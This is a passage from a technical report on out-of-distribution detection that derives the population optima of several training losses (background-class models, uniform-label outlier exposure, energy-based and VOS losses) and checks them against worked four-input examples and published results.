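Contamination makes the ranking harder to learn from finite data. The table shows the optimal discriminator output at λ = 1 for samples with different shares of inliers.

| Input | Pure outliers | Half inliers | 90% inliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.909 | 0.645 | 0.524 |
| B | 0.857 | 0.632 | 0.522 |
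| C | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.476 |
| D | 0.077 | 0.133 | 0.323 |

The order is the same in every column, but the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.052 to 0.002, so a much smaller error can reverse them. The theoretical guarantee of Katz-Samuels and colleagues weakens similarly as the share of outliers falls, because part of their error bound is inversely proportional to that share.

In their experiments, both methods did worse when outliers made up only a small share of the training sample. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers and random web images as the outliers in both training and testing, WOODS had a false positive rate of 45.6% at 95% TPR when the training sample was pure outliers. The rate was 45.0% when half the sample was outliers, 55.5% at one tenth and 62.5% at one twentieth. The rate for outlier exposure with uniform labels rose more, from 44.3% with pure outliers to 75.3% at one twentieth.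 Shah, who tried WOODS on plant photographs, mixed inliers and outliers in roughly equal parts, which is mild contamination by these results, and a deployed system may well see far fewer outliers.

The reassuring result about rankings does not extend to s2. With contaminated data, the optimal discriminator output is

M / (M + λ) = [ 1 / (1 + λπ) ] · L / (L + λ*), where λ* = λ(1 − π) / (1 + λπ).

The factor in square brackets is the same for every input, so apart from it, contamination has the same effect as replacing λ with the smaller weight λ*. This leaves the ranking by s1 unchanged but makes s2 rely more on the class posterior. If half the outlier sample is inliers and λ = 1, then λ* = 1/3. The s2 score of B becomes 0.253 and that of C becomes 0.380, so they swap places. In this example, they swap if more than one in 13 of the supposed outliers is an inlier. A background-class model trained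 on loosely filtered web images could therefore have a sound s1 but an s2 that relies on the class posterior more than its user intended.

### Recovering the density ratio

If the only task is detection and the threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers, M works as well as L. The scale of L matters when the threshold is derived from penalties assigned to errors, or when the ratio has to be combined with class probabilities, as in s2. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the Neyman–Pearson argument for wild data needs a fixed limit on the share of inliers flagged. They instead want to limit the total share of inputs rejected, and to reject likely misclassifications as well as outliers, so they need L itself.

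If the discriminator was trained with λ = 1 and has logit v(x), then e^(−v(x)) estimates

1 / M(x) = p(x|mix) / p(x|in) = π + (1 − π) / L(x).

Rearranging gives their correction:

L(x) = (1 − π) / ( e^(−v(x)) − π ).

For any other training weight, one first divides e^(−v(x)) by λ. With π = 0.9, 1/M at A is 0.91, and the formula gives the correct value, 0.1/0.01 = 10.

The subtraction makes the correction sensitive to small errors for typical inliers. If the network's estimate at A is 0.92 instead of 0.91, the recovered ratio is 5 instead of 10. If the estimate is 0.89, the ratio is negative, which is impossible. The correction is much less sensitive at D, where 1/M is 2.1 and an error of 0.01 changes the recovered ratio by less than 1%.

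The correction also requires π, which is usually unknown in deployment. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate it from a set of strict inliers, which are inputs that the out-distribution never produces. For such an input, p(x|out) = 0 and 1/M(x) = π, so the average of e^(−v(x)) over the set estimates π.

They suggest choosing prototypical training examples as strict inliers or, more simply, taking a random subset of the inliers. In their experiments they did the latter, holding out 5% of the inlier test set. But a random subset is valid only if outliers never look like inliers. The average of 1/M over all inliers is

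Σₓ p(x|in) · p(x|mix) / p(x|in) = Σₓ p(x|mix),

summed over the inputs that inliers can produce. This equals π plus the share of the wild sample made up of outliers that fall among those inputs. If inliers and outliers have disjoint supports, the second part is zero and the estimate is right. In the four-input example, inliers can produce every input, so the average is 1 whatever the true π is, and the formula for L breaks down.

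Picking prototypical inliers works better. The best choice in the example is A, which gives an estimate of 0.91 when the true share is 0.90. The estimate is slightly too high because 5% of outliers are also As. More data would not remove this error, because the same wild sample could also consist of 91% inliers and 9% outliers of a different kind, none of which are As. Telling these two cases apart requires an assumption about the outliers.

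The effect of an error of 0.01 in π depends on the input. With π set to 0.91, the recovered ratio is infinite for A and 13.5 for B, whose true ratio is 6. For C and D it is 0.47 and 0.076, close to the true values of 0.5 and 0.083. A detector with its threshold at L = 1 would make the same decisions as before, but one with a threshold of 8 would accept B, which it should flag.

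## What uniform-label outlier exposure estimates

Unlike training with a background class, outlier exposure with uniform labels has no separate output for outliers. The same K inlier-class probabilities must both classify an input and convey uncertainty about it. The objective is the usual cross-entropy on inliers plus λ times the cross-entropy to uniform labels on surrogate outliers.

### The population optimum

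As before, we can choose the best output at each x separately. A given x contributes

p(x|in) Σₖ p(k|x,in) [−log p̂(k|x)] + λ p(x|out) Σₖ (1/K) [−log p̂(k|x)].

Dividing by p(x|in) + λ p(x|out), which doesn't depend on the network, turns the two weights into p(in|x) and 1 − p(in|x). Collecting the terms for each class then gives

−Σₖ tₖ log p̂(k|x), where tₖ = p(in|x) · p(k|x,in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K.

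The numbers t₁ to t_K are non-negative and sum to 1. The expression is therefore an ordinary cross-entropy with t as its target, and the best output is t itself:

p̂(k|x) = p(in|x) · p(k|x,in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K.

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the same theorem with Lagrange multipliers.

The formula describes an ordinary classifier for data in which outliers have random labels. Assigning each outlier one of the K classes uniformly at random during training would give the same expected loss, and so the same optimum. Wan and colleagues tried random labels as a control for another method. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, the average AUROC on near outliers was 94.76% with random labels and 94.82% with uniform ones. With CIFAR-100, it was 88.49% and 88.30%. The gaps were larger on far outliers, where random labels were 0.6 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points better on CIFAR-100. These results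 are roughly what one would expect from two losses with the same optimum and some noise in training.

The background-class model gave 0.343 to the most likely class, 0.514 to the other three together and 0.143 to the background. In B's outputs at λ = 1, outlier exposure splits the 0.143 equally among the four inlier classes, so the most likely class gets 0.379 and the other three together get 0.621.

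Adding the same amount to every class doesn't change which class is most probable, so the optimal classifier predicts the same class as an ordinary one wherever p(in|x) is above zero. Lee and colleagues worried that their penalty might hurt classification, but accuracy rose slightly in both of their experiments, from 93.82% to 94.23% on house numbers and from 80.14% to 80.56% on CIFAR-10. They credited the expressive power of deep networks. This is consistent with the theorem, because the population optimum assumes a model that can represent any function.

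### The score s3

Outlier exposure uses the MSP as its score. With m(x) for the largest class posterior, as before, the MSP of the optimal network is

s3(x) = p(in|x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K.

It differs from s2, which is p(in|x) · m(x), only by the term (1 − p(in|x))/K, the share of the outlier probability that the top class receives.

| Input | s1, λ = 1 | s2, λ = 1 | s3, λ = 1 | s3, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
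| A | 0.909 | 0.864 | 0.886 | 0.717 |
| B | 0.857 | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.332 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.483 | 0.314 |
| D | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.262 | 0.252 |

At λ = 1, s1 and s2 both rank B above C, but s3 ranks C above B, so s3 is equivalent to neither. The reversal also lowers the AUROC from 0.8925 to 0.81, even though the training outliers are exactly the ones to be detected and the network has learned its objective perfectly.

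The reversal comes from subtracting 1/K, which is 0.25 here. C's largest class posterior is 0.95 and B's is 0.40, a ratio of 2.4. After the subtraction, they are 0.70 and 0.15, a ratio of 4.7. To outrank C, B therefore needs an inlier posterior more than about 2.4 times as high as C's under s2, and 4.7 times as high under s3. At λ = 1, B's is 2.6 times as high, which is enough only under s2. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe this as s3 putting more emphasis on the classifier.

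With many classes, 1/K is small and the two scores mostly agree. If K were 100 and the posteriors stayed at 0.95 and 0.40, the required ratio would be 2.41 for s3 and 2.38 for s2. The scores would still differ for inputs whose largest posterior is close to 1/K.

Raising λ gives the inlier posterior more influence. B and C tie at λ = 3, and at λ = 5 the order is optimal: A, B, C, D. Raising λ doesn't always produce the optimal order, because as λ grows, the ranking by s3 approaches the ranking by L(x) · (m(x) − 1/K), which still depends on the class posterior. If B's density ratio were 2 instead of 6, its inlier posterior could never be more than four times C's, so no λ would put B above C.

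Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks with outlier exposure at several values of the weight λ, using OpenImages photographs as the surrogate outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, raising λ from 0.1 to 2 cut the false positive rate on held-out OpenImages photographs from 12.60% to 1.67%. On CIFAR-100 images, which the network had not seen in training, the rate rose from 48.37% to 55.99%. Both changes are consistent with a score that relies more on the inlier posterior and less on the class posterior. They don't prove it, because a larger λ also gives outliers more influence on what the network learns.

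Inliers among the surrogate outliers have the opposite effect. As with s2, they lower the effective outlier weight from λ to λ*. At λ = 5, B and C swap back once more than 10% of the surrogate outliers are inliers.

*Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) deals with such samples by changing the loss. A classifier is usually confident about a hidden inlier, so it assigns most classes a probability near zero, and the cross-entropy to the uniform label becomes very large. The method replaces this term with a polynomial derived from its Taylor expansion. The polynomial stays finite when a probability reaches zero, which limits a hidden inlier's influence on training. The formula for the optimum no longer applies exactly, because the new penalty isn't a cross-entropy.

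s3 also can't be read as the probability of a correct answer when some inputs are outliers. An outlier has no correct class, so the probability that x is an inlier and that the classifier names its class correctly is s2. For D at λ = 1, the network's confidence is 0.262, but the answer is correct only 3.1% of the time.

### Coins and poker chips

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which s3 fails completely on some inliers. A classifier takes photographs of one-euro coins and predicts the issuing country. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same everywhere. For each country, half of the photographs show the national side and half show the common side. The surrogate outliers are photographs of poker chips, which nobody would mistake for a coin.

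For a photograph of the common side, every country is equally likely, so p(k|x,in) = 1/K. Substituting this into the optimum gives

p̂(k|x) = p(in|x)/K + (1 − p(in|x))/K = 1/K,

whatever the inlier posterior is. For a poker chip, p(in|x) = 0 and the output is again 1/K for every country. (The appendix of Bitterwolf and colleagues prints the chip's inlier posterior as 1 and its s3 as 1. The posterior should be 0, which makes s3 equal to 1/K, as their argument needs.)

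The common side and the chip have the same K probabilities, so no other score computed from those probabilities can separate them either. A discriminator can, because its target is 1 for both sides of the coin and 0 for the chip. Even s2 can, because it is 1/K for the common side and 0 for the chip.

Under s3, national sides score 1, higher than every chip, while common sides tie with every chip. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 75%, compared with 100% for the discriminator. The false positive rate is much worse, because to accept 95% of the coins, the detector has to accept 90% of the common sides and therefore 90% of the chips, even if it breaks ties at random.

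Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that if each country has the same set of common-side photographs and every training step uses all the data, the loss for a common side is identical to the loss for a chip. Better optimisation wouldn't help, because the same output minimises the loss on both. Partly because of this example, they recommend s2 as the safest choice when little is known about the application, computed either from a background-class model or from a classifier and discriminator that share a network.

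Real classes are rarely this evenly balanced on any input, but B is a milder case of the same problem. It is a common inlier, and outlier exposure moves it towards the outliers only because its class is ambiguous.

### Recovering the inlier posterior

The coin example raises the question of when the K outputs do determine p(in|x). Every class receives at least (1 − p(in|x))/K, its share of the random outlier labels. The smallest output is therefore at least that large, and rearranging gives

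p(in|x) ≥ 1 − K · minₖ p̂(k|x).

This follows directly from the theorem. The two sides are equal if at least one class has zero posterior at x, since the output for that class comes entirely from the outlier labels. Otherwise, the right-hand side equals

p(in|x) · (1 − K · minₖ p(k|x,in)),

which is too low.

Whether this matters for B depends on the classes other than the most likely one. Suppose their posteriors are 0.30, 0.30 and 0. At λ = 1, the smallest output is then 0.0357, and 1 − 4 × 0.0357 = 0.857, the correct inlier posterior. But if all three posteriors are 0.20, the smallest output is 0.207 and the expression gives only 0.171. The four outputs are then 0.379, 0.207, 0.207 and 0.207, which could come from any inlier posterior between 0.171 and 1. At 0.171, x would be a mostly outlying input whose class is certain, and at 1 it would be a certain inlier with an ambiguous class.

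If every input has at least one class with zero posterior probability, the network's smallest output is a better detection score than its largest. For example, if the class posteriors are 0.95, 0.05, 0 and 0 for A and C, and 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0 for B and D, the smallest outputs at λ = 1 are 0.023, 0.036, 0.167 and 0.231 for A to D. Giving higher scores to inputs with lower smallest outputs restores the order A, B, C, D and the AUROC of 0.8925.

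This is probably common with 100 classes, since few photographs could plausibly belong to all of them, but the formula is sensitive to estimation error. It multiplies the smallest output by K, so with 100 classes an error of 0.001 in that output changes the estimate of p(in|x) by 0.1. The minimum of many noisy outputs also tends to be too low, which makes the estimate of p(in|x) too high.

A separately trained ordinary classifier removes most of the ambiguity. It estimates p(k|x,in), and for any class whose posterior differs from 1/K,

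p(in|x) = (p̂(k|x) − 1/K) / (p(k|x,in) − 1/K).

For A, this is (0.886 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25) = 0.909. The formula still gives no value for the common side of the coin, because the numerator and denominator are both zero there for every class.

### Entropy in the score and in the loss

Some detectors use the entropy of the K probabilities, −Σₖ p̂(k|x) log p̂(k|x), and flag inputs for which it is high. Using entropy as the score doesn't change the network's optimum, but it can change the ranking because entropy depends on all K outputs. With the class posteriors from the last example, which rule out at least one class for each input, the entropies of A to D are 0.46, 1.21, 1.26 and 1.39 nats, so B now correctly ranks above C. But if the less likely classes share the remaining probability equally, the largest output determines all the others, and entropy gives the same ranking as s3. Either way,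 entropy can't separate the common sides of coins from poker chips, since both have the maximum entropy, log K.

The training loss can also reward high entropy on outliers directly. This penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ u) from the prediction p to the uniform distribution u, whereas uniform labels penalise the reverse divergence, KL(u ‖ p).

The optimum for the entropy loss has no simple formula. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that

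p(in|x) · p(k|x,in) / p̂(k|x) − (1 − p(in|x)) · log p̂(k|x)

must have the same value for every class k. If the less likely classes share the remaining probability equally, solving this numerically at λ = 1 gives largest outputs of 0.925, 0.377, 0.468 and 0.261 for A to D. These are close to s3 and in the same order, so the AUROC is again 0.81. The loss also fails on the coins, because uniform class posteriors still lead to uniform outputs.

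The larger difference between maximising entropy and using uniform labels is in how they train the network. When the network assigns an outlier to one class with near certainty, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits is close to zero, so training does little to correct the mistake. With uniform labels, the gradient for logit k is p̂(k|x) − 1/K, which is large for the predicted class in this case.

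### Outlier labels that are not uniform

The derivation works for any outlier labels that don't depend on the network. If outliers at x have the average label distribution τ(x), with τₖ(x) for class k, the optimum is

p̂(k|x) = p(in|x) · p(k|x,in) + (1 − p(in|x)) · τₖ(x).

For imbalanced classes, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the outlier label, though uniform labels worked well enough on their datasets. Class frequencies make sense as a statement of ignorance, but training with them can make the MSP misrank inputs. The classes in the apple-leaf data of Shah range from 31% of the images for scab to 8% for powdery mildew. With these frequencies as the label, a certain outlier would have an MSP of 0.31. An input with a 20% chance of being an inlier, and certain to show mildew if it is one, would have an MSP of only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.26, so the certain outlier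 would be ranked as more likely to be an inlier. With uniform labels, the MSPs would be 0.20 for the certain outlier and 0.36 for the other input, which is the right order.

A method called MixOE gives the network blends of inliers and outliers. As Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe it, a blend contains a fraction μ of an inlier image and 1 − μ of an outlier image, and its label is

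μ · (the inlier's label) + (1 − μ) · (the uniform label).

This is the theorem's optimum for an input whose class is certain and whose inlier posterior is μ. MixOE specifies the output on such blends, whereas ordinary outlier exposure leaves it to extrapolation unless the blends occur in the data. But a half-and-half blend may not have an even chance of being an inlier, so MixOE's target is an assumption about the region between the two distributions.

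Shinohara and colleagues add a term that makes the logits of a blend of two images match the same blend of the images' logits. In one setting, with bird species as the inliers, this raised MixOE's AUROC from 99.32% to 99.82% but lowered classification accuracy from 84.88% to 79.63%. Uniform labels alone needn't lower accuracy at the optimum, but a constraint on how the logits vary between images can.

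### The case against uniform labels

Wan and colleagues argue that uniform labels are the wrong target. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it resembles a truck much more than a cat, and a uniform label discards this information. They call the result over-softening. Their argument has three steps:

1. A small gradient step towards uniform labels reduces the differences between an outlier's logits.
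2. Reducing these differences too far makes the gap between the average MSP of inliers and that of outliers smaller than it could be.
3. Softened versions of the network's own predictions reduce the differences less than uniform labels do, so they should be better labels.

Step 1 is correct, and so is the comparison in step 3. The conclusion depends on step 2, for which they derive an upper bound on the gap in average MSP. Let μ_in and μ_out be the average differences between the two largest logits for inliers and outliers, and let ν² be the variance of this difference among outliers. The bound is

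1/(1 + e^(−μ_in)) − g(μ_out) − ½ g′(μ_out) ν² + R, with g(t) = 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−t)),

where R collects the remaining terms. Wan and colleagues read the variance term as a penalty for excessive softening. But if every outlier gets a uniform output, the two largest logits are always equal, so μ_out and ν² are both zero. The variance term then vanishes and g(0) = 1/K, the lowest value that g can take here. Apart from R, the bound is therefore highest when the outputs are uniform. With ten classes and no variance, raising μ_out from 0 to 1 lowers it by 0.13. Even if ν² stays fixed at a positive value, the bound rises as μ_out shrinks throughout the range that the proof assumes, μ_out ≤ log(K − 1).

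The unexamined remainder R doesn't fix the argument, because it also includes the error from replacing a term in a lower bound with a larger one. Even a smaller upper bound on the gap wouldn't prove that the gap is smaller. The general formula for outlier labels also suggests the opposite conclusion. For an input that only outliers produce, the optimal MSP is the largest entry of τ(x), which is at least 1/K. Labelling a school bus as 40% truck gives it a higher MSP than a uniform label would, which makes it harder to detect with that score.

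AOE, the method Wan and colleagues propose, doesn't keep such labels at its optimum. It softens the prediction, making it more even, by dividing the logits by a learned temperature T between 1 and 10 before the softmax. For outliers, the joint version of the loss then adds one penalty for the distance between the softened prediction and the uniform distribution, and another for the distance between the original and softened predictions. Both are zero when the prediction is uniform, and for any finite T the first is positive otherwise. The population optimum is therefore uniform on inputs that only outliers produce, as in ordinary outlier exposure. If inliers and outliers have disjoint supports, the two methods have the same optimum everywhere on those supports.

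At T = 1, softening has no effect, leaving only a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution. Wan and colleagues observed that the learned temperature settled between 1.5 and 2 and then fell gradually towards the end of training, so the loss moved closer to ordinary outlier exposure.

AOE nevertheless did better in the experiments. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, the false positive rate fell from 19.84% to 17.44% on near outliers and from 13.13% to 10.62% on far ones. With CIFAR-100, it fell only from 30.73% to 30.09% on near outliers but from 54.82% to 46.12% on far ones. If AOE helped by preserving resemblances between outliers and classes, we would expect the largest improvement on near outliers. Most of the CIFAR-100 improvement instead came from images of house numbers, which don't resemble any particular CIFAR-100 class. The rate on those images dropped from 51.84% to 24.72%.

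Randomly chosen soft labels, which contain no information about resemblance, reduced the far-outlier rate for CIFAR-100 to 50.19%, a reduction about half as large as AOE's. These labels have the same population optimum as uniform ones if they favour no class on average. They did slightly worse than uniform labels on CIFAR-10's far outliers, and the CIFAR-100 results varied by several points between runs. AOE's gains most likely arise because its loss changes the path of training and how the network extrapolates to unfamiliar images. Wan and colleagues expect little advantage when the surrogate outliers are far from all the inlier classes, since the softened labels are then nearly uniform.

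## What energy-based losses estimate

With uniform labels, the K class probabilities have to do two jobs, and the coin example showed that they can't always do both. But a classifier's K logits also contain a number that the class probabilities leave unused, the energy:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp f_k(x).

Energy-based detectors flag inputs with high energy, so their score is −E(x).

### The number that classification leaves free

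Adding the same number c to every logit at x leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by c. Each logit can be written as

f_k(x) = log p̂(k|x) − E(x),

so a network can combine any class probabilities with any energy.

Cross-entropy on inliers depends only on the class probabilities, so its population optimum does not determine the energy. Suppose a perfectly trained classifier has logits log p(k|x,in) + c(x). The class posteriors sum to 1, so −E(x) = c(x). In the four-input example, c(x) = log L(x) makes the energy an optimal detector, with an AUROC of 0.8925. With c(x) = −log L(x), the AUROC is 0.1075. The training loss is the same in both cases, so any ability of an ordinary classifier's energy to detect outliers must come from the architecture and the course of training.

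In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) computed the negative energy, −E, from an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and compared it with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on six outlier sets. Replacing the MSP with −E lowered the average false positive rate from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. The AUROC fell for textures and house numbers. They attribute the improvement to cross-entropy training, which they argue pushes down the energy of inliers.

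The gradient of the loss shows when this happens. For logit k it is p̂(k|x) − 1 if k is the correct label and p̂(k|x) otherwise, so the K gradients sum to zero. If the last layer is linear, ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of its K weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero. The logits of every input then average roughly zero, which gives

−E(x) ≈ −(1/K) Σₖ log p̂(k|x).

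This is the cross-entropy to uniform labels, which outlier exposure minimises on outliers. In such a network, the energy only summarises the class probabilities, as entropy does. It is low when the classifier gives most classes very low probability, which training on clearly labelled inliers encourages. In the four-input example, if the less likely classes share the remaining probability equally, this score ranks the inputs in the same order as the MSP.

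Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of energy with two images, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number. Their MSPs are 1.0 and 0.99, and their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. Only the ranking matters, and both scores rank the pair correctly, so the wider gap in energy is not in itself an advantage. The gap may also reflect only the class probabilities. If the logits average zero, the energies imply that the nine lower-probability classes have typical probabilities of about 4 in a million for the photograph and 4 in 10,000 for the house number.

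### Energy as a log density

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, give the free number a meaning. They treat exp f_k(x)/Z as the joint density of input x and label k, where Z is a single constant that makes the total probability 1. Summing over the labels gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z.

Dividing the joint density by p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual softmax probabilities. Any classifier therefore defines a density over inputs (provided Z is finite), but this density need not resemble the true density p(x|in). Grathwohl and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every logit at x changes log p(x) without changing the classifier.

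The training objective includes log p(x) to make the two densities match. Following its gradient lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model's density, which prevents the network from simply lowering the energy everywhere. At the optimum, −E(x) equals log p(x|in) plus a constant that is the same for all inputs, whereas cross-entropy alone allows this offset to vary between inputs.

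Sampling from the model is the hard part. Grathwohl and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image towards lower energy and adds a little noise. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, a 2026 paper on such models, uses the same sampler. Sustek (2023) reports in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* that the samples are often too poor, and that training can diverge and need restarting. *No MCMC for me* (2020) replaces this sampler with a learned one. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that uniform noise is no substitute for the model's samples, because a network learns to recognise noise too easily.

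Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the energy of an ordinary classifier "provably aligned" with the input density. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, similarly say that it is proportional to log p(x) up to an unknown factor. They infer this from

p(y|x) = p(x,y) / p(x) = exp f_y(x) / Σₖ exp f_k(x).

But two equal fractions can have different denominators, so the equation still holds if p(x) equals the sum of exponentials times a factor that varies with x. Depending on that factor, ranking the inputs by p(x) can produce any order.

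Published results suggest that the energy of an ordinary classifier detects something other than low density. If energy worked because it approximated a log density, training it to be one should improve detection. But for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers, Liu and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.91 for the energy of an ordinary classifier and 0.67 for the log density from Grathwohl and colleagues' model. The figures are 0.87 and 0.67 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and 0.78 and 0.75 for distinguishing it from celebrity faces. The comparison isn't decisive, because the networks differ in other ways too and poor samples may have made the density estimate inaccurate.

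### The squared-hinge loss

Surrogate outliers can fix the energy without any sampling from the model. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a classifier with two margins, m_in < m_out, and penalise inliers whose energy is above m_in and outliers whose energy is below m_out. With an outlier weight included, the objective is

E over inliers [−log p̂(y|x)] + β · { E over inliers [max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + λ · E over surrogate outliers [max(0, m_out − E(x))²] }.

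Liu and colleagues set β, the weight that balances detection against classification, to 0.1. They call this weight λ, but in this report λ is the weight that balances outliers against inliers, which is 1 in their loss.

Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the population optimum. Because any class probabilities can go with any energy, the two parts of the loss can be minimised separately. The first part gives p̂(k|x) = p(k|x,in), as in an ordinary classifier. For the second, write η for the inlier posterior p(in|x). Up to a factor that doesn't depend on the network, the energy loss at x is

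η · max(0, E − m_in)² + (1 − η) · max(0, m_out − E)².

1. Suppose 0 < η < 1. If E is at or below m_in, only the outlier term is active, so raising E reduces the loss.
2. If E is at or above m_out, only the inlier term is active, so lowering E reduces the loss.
3. Between the margins both terms are active, and the derivative is zero when η(E − m_in) = (1 − η)(m_out − E).

Solving for E gives

E*(x) = p(in|x) · m_in + (1 − p(in|x)) · m_out.

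Between the margins, minimizing the loss is least-squares regression with target m_in for inliers and m_out for outliers. The optimal energy E* is therefore the average target at x. Since m_in is below m_out, −E* strictly increases with p(in|x), so it is equivalent to s1 and to the density ratio.

The best margins Liu and colleagues found were −23 and −5 for CIFAR-10, and −27 and −5 for CIFAR-100. With the CIFAR-10 margins, E* = −5 − 18 · p(in|x). For the four inputs, the optimal energies are:

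| Input | Margins −23 and −5, λ = 1 | Margins −23 and −5, λ = 0.25 | Margins −27 and −5, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −21.36 | −22.56 | −25.00 |
| B | −20.43 | −22.28 | −23.86 |
| C | −11.00 | −17.00 | −12.33 |
| D | −6.38 | −9.50 | −6.69 |

The order is A, B, C, D in every column. An energy E also gives the inlier posterior, which is (m_out − E)/(m_out − m_in). With the first pair of margins, an energy of −14 means an inlier and an outlier are equally likely.

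The main text of Liu and colleagues' paper swaps the search ranges for the two margins, giving m_in between −7 and −3 and m_out between −27 and −15. With these margins, both penalties would be zero at every energy from m_out to m_in, so a network could minimize both penalties by giving all inputs the same energy in that range. The values in the appendix are in the right order.

The loss also solves the coin problem. Suppose there are 20 countries. For the common side of a coin, the optimal network can set all 20 logits to about 20, which gives an energy of −23. For a poker chip it can set them all to about 2, which gives an energy of −5. The class probabilities are 1/20 in both cases, but the energies differ by 18.

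The optimum is not unique for inputs that only one distribution can produce. If p(in|x) = 1, any energy at or below m_in gives zero energy loss, and if p(in|x) = 0, so does any energy at or above m_out. This freedom doesn't affect detection of the training outliers, because all the certain inliers still rank above all the certain outliers. But s1 gives all the certain inliers the same score, while the energy may rank them in any order. The same is true of the certain outliers. If inliers and surrogate outliers have disjoint supports, every training input is either a certain inlier or a certain outlier. The loss then only requires the energies of the two groups to be at least m_out − m_in apart.

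### Logistic losses on the energy

VOS, the method of Du and colleagues, replaces the squared hinge with a logistic loss, which needs no margins. It passes the energy through a small learned network φ and models the probability that x is an inlier as

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp φ(E(x))).

This is a binary discriminator with logit −φ(E(x)), so at the population optimum

−φ(E*(x)) = log L(x) − log λ.

(Du and colleagues motivate the loss by counting mistakes, but the count they print is of correct decisions: outliers with positive energy and inliers with negative energy. The logistic loss itself has the right signs.)

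If φ(E) = E, the optimal negative energies at λ = 1 are the discriminator logits from earlier. Adding this loss to the usual cross-entropy with equal weight gives exactly the background-class loss, with the background logit fixed at zero. A learned φ changes the optimal energies but not the optimal q, as long as φ can produce the required values.

The score q(x) is therefore equivalent to L(x) for any such φ. The raw score −E(x) is equivalent to L(x) only if φ is strictly increasing, and the loss doesn't enforce this. If φ(E) = −E, the optimal network gives inliers high energies, and −E ranks every pair in the wrong order. Du and colleagues describe q as their score. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026), a successor to VOS, uses the raw energy.

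The L in these formulas refers to synthesised outliers. VOS fits a Gaussian to the internal features of each class, with a covariance matrix shared by all classes. It then draws 10,000 points per class and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier. To see what this implies, suppose there is only one class and its features really are Gaussian. The outliers then have the same density as the inliers in the tail, except that it is scaled up by 1/P, where P is the tail's share of the inliers, about one in 10,000. The density ratio is

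- P everywhere in the tail,
- infinite everywhere else, because no outliers occur there.

The optimal discriminator therefore gives one score to the whole tail and another to everything else. It estimates whether the feature density is below a cut-off, which fits Du and colleagues' stated aim of "level-set estimation". This is the earlier density threshold applied to features instead of pixels.

A network may be unable to reach this optimum through its raw energy. The logits are linear in the features that VOS samples, so −E is a convex function of those features, even with the positive class weights that VOS can learn inside the sum. The virtual outliers of a class lie symmetrically around its mean, and the average of a convex function at two opposite points is at least its value at their midpoint. The average score −E of these outliers is therefore at least as high as the score of the class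 mean. The learned φ can compensate by classifying both very high and very low energies as outliers, but the raw energy is then not a valid detection score.

The same limit applies to Karzanov and Detyniecki's method. It creates outliers by stepping away from a class mean along a direction in which the features vary little, with a randomly chosen sign. Any improvement in its raw energy score therefore probably comes from changes to the features, not from approaching the population optimum.

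Karzanov and Detyniecki also replace the logistic loss with a hinge on pairs,

max(0, E(x) − E(z) + m), for an inlier x and an outlier z.

As printed, their loss has the opposite sign and would push the energy of inliers up, which works against their detector. Liu and colleagues also tried a pairwise hinge loss and found that the difference between the energies could be stable while the energies themselves were not. This makes sense, because adding a constant to all energies doesn't change the hinge loss.

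With a fixed margin m, the pairwise hinge doesn't always recover the ranking by L either. In the four-input example, the loss is lowest when −E is m higher at C than at D and m higher at B than at C, but −E at A can be anywhere from 0 to m above its value at B without changing the loss. Raising −E at A within this range reduces the penalty when A is the inlier and B the outlier, but increases it when A is the outlier and the inlier is B, C or D. In this example, the two effects cancel. If the inlier share of A were 0.49 instead of 0.50 and that of B were 0.31 instead of 0.30, the loss would be lowest with A and B tied, although their density ratios would be 9.8 and 6.2.

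Losses with equivalent optima can also give different results in practice. Du (2025) compared the logistic, squared-hinge and extra-class losses on the same kind of virtual outliers in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, and the false positive rate of a street-object detector ranged from 44.27% to 54.29%.

### The losses side by side

The table collects the main losses covered so far. Here η is the inlier posterior and pₖ is the class posterior for label k.

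| Training loss | Population optimum | Natural score | Equivalent to L(x)? | Ranking depends on λ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on inliers only | Class probabilities pₖ, energy undetermined | MSP | No | No λ in the loss |
| Maximum likelihood on inliers | Inlier density | Density | Only if L increases with the density, as for uniform outliers | No λ in the loss |
| Discriminator with cross-entropy or another strictly proper loss | η, or a transformation of it | s1 | Yes | No |
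| Discriminator with hinge loss | Sign of L − λ | Network output | No, it creates ties | Yes |
| WOODS, with a limit on flagged inliers | Accept if L is above a cut-off | Network output | No, it creates ties | No, the limit sets the cut-off |
| Background class | η pₖ for class k, 1 − η for the background | s1 | Yes | No |
| Background class | As above | s2 | No | Yes |
| Uniform labels on outliers | η pₖ + (1 − η)/K | s3 | No | Yes |
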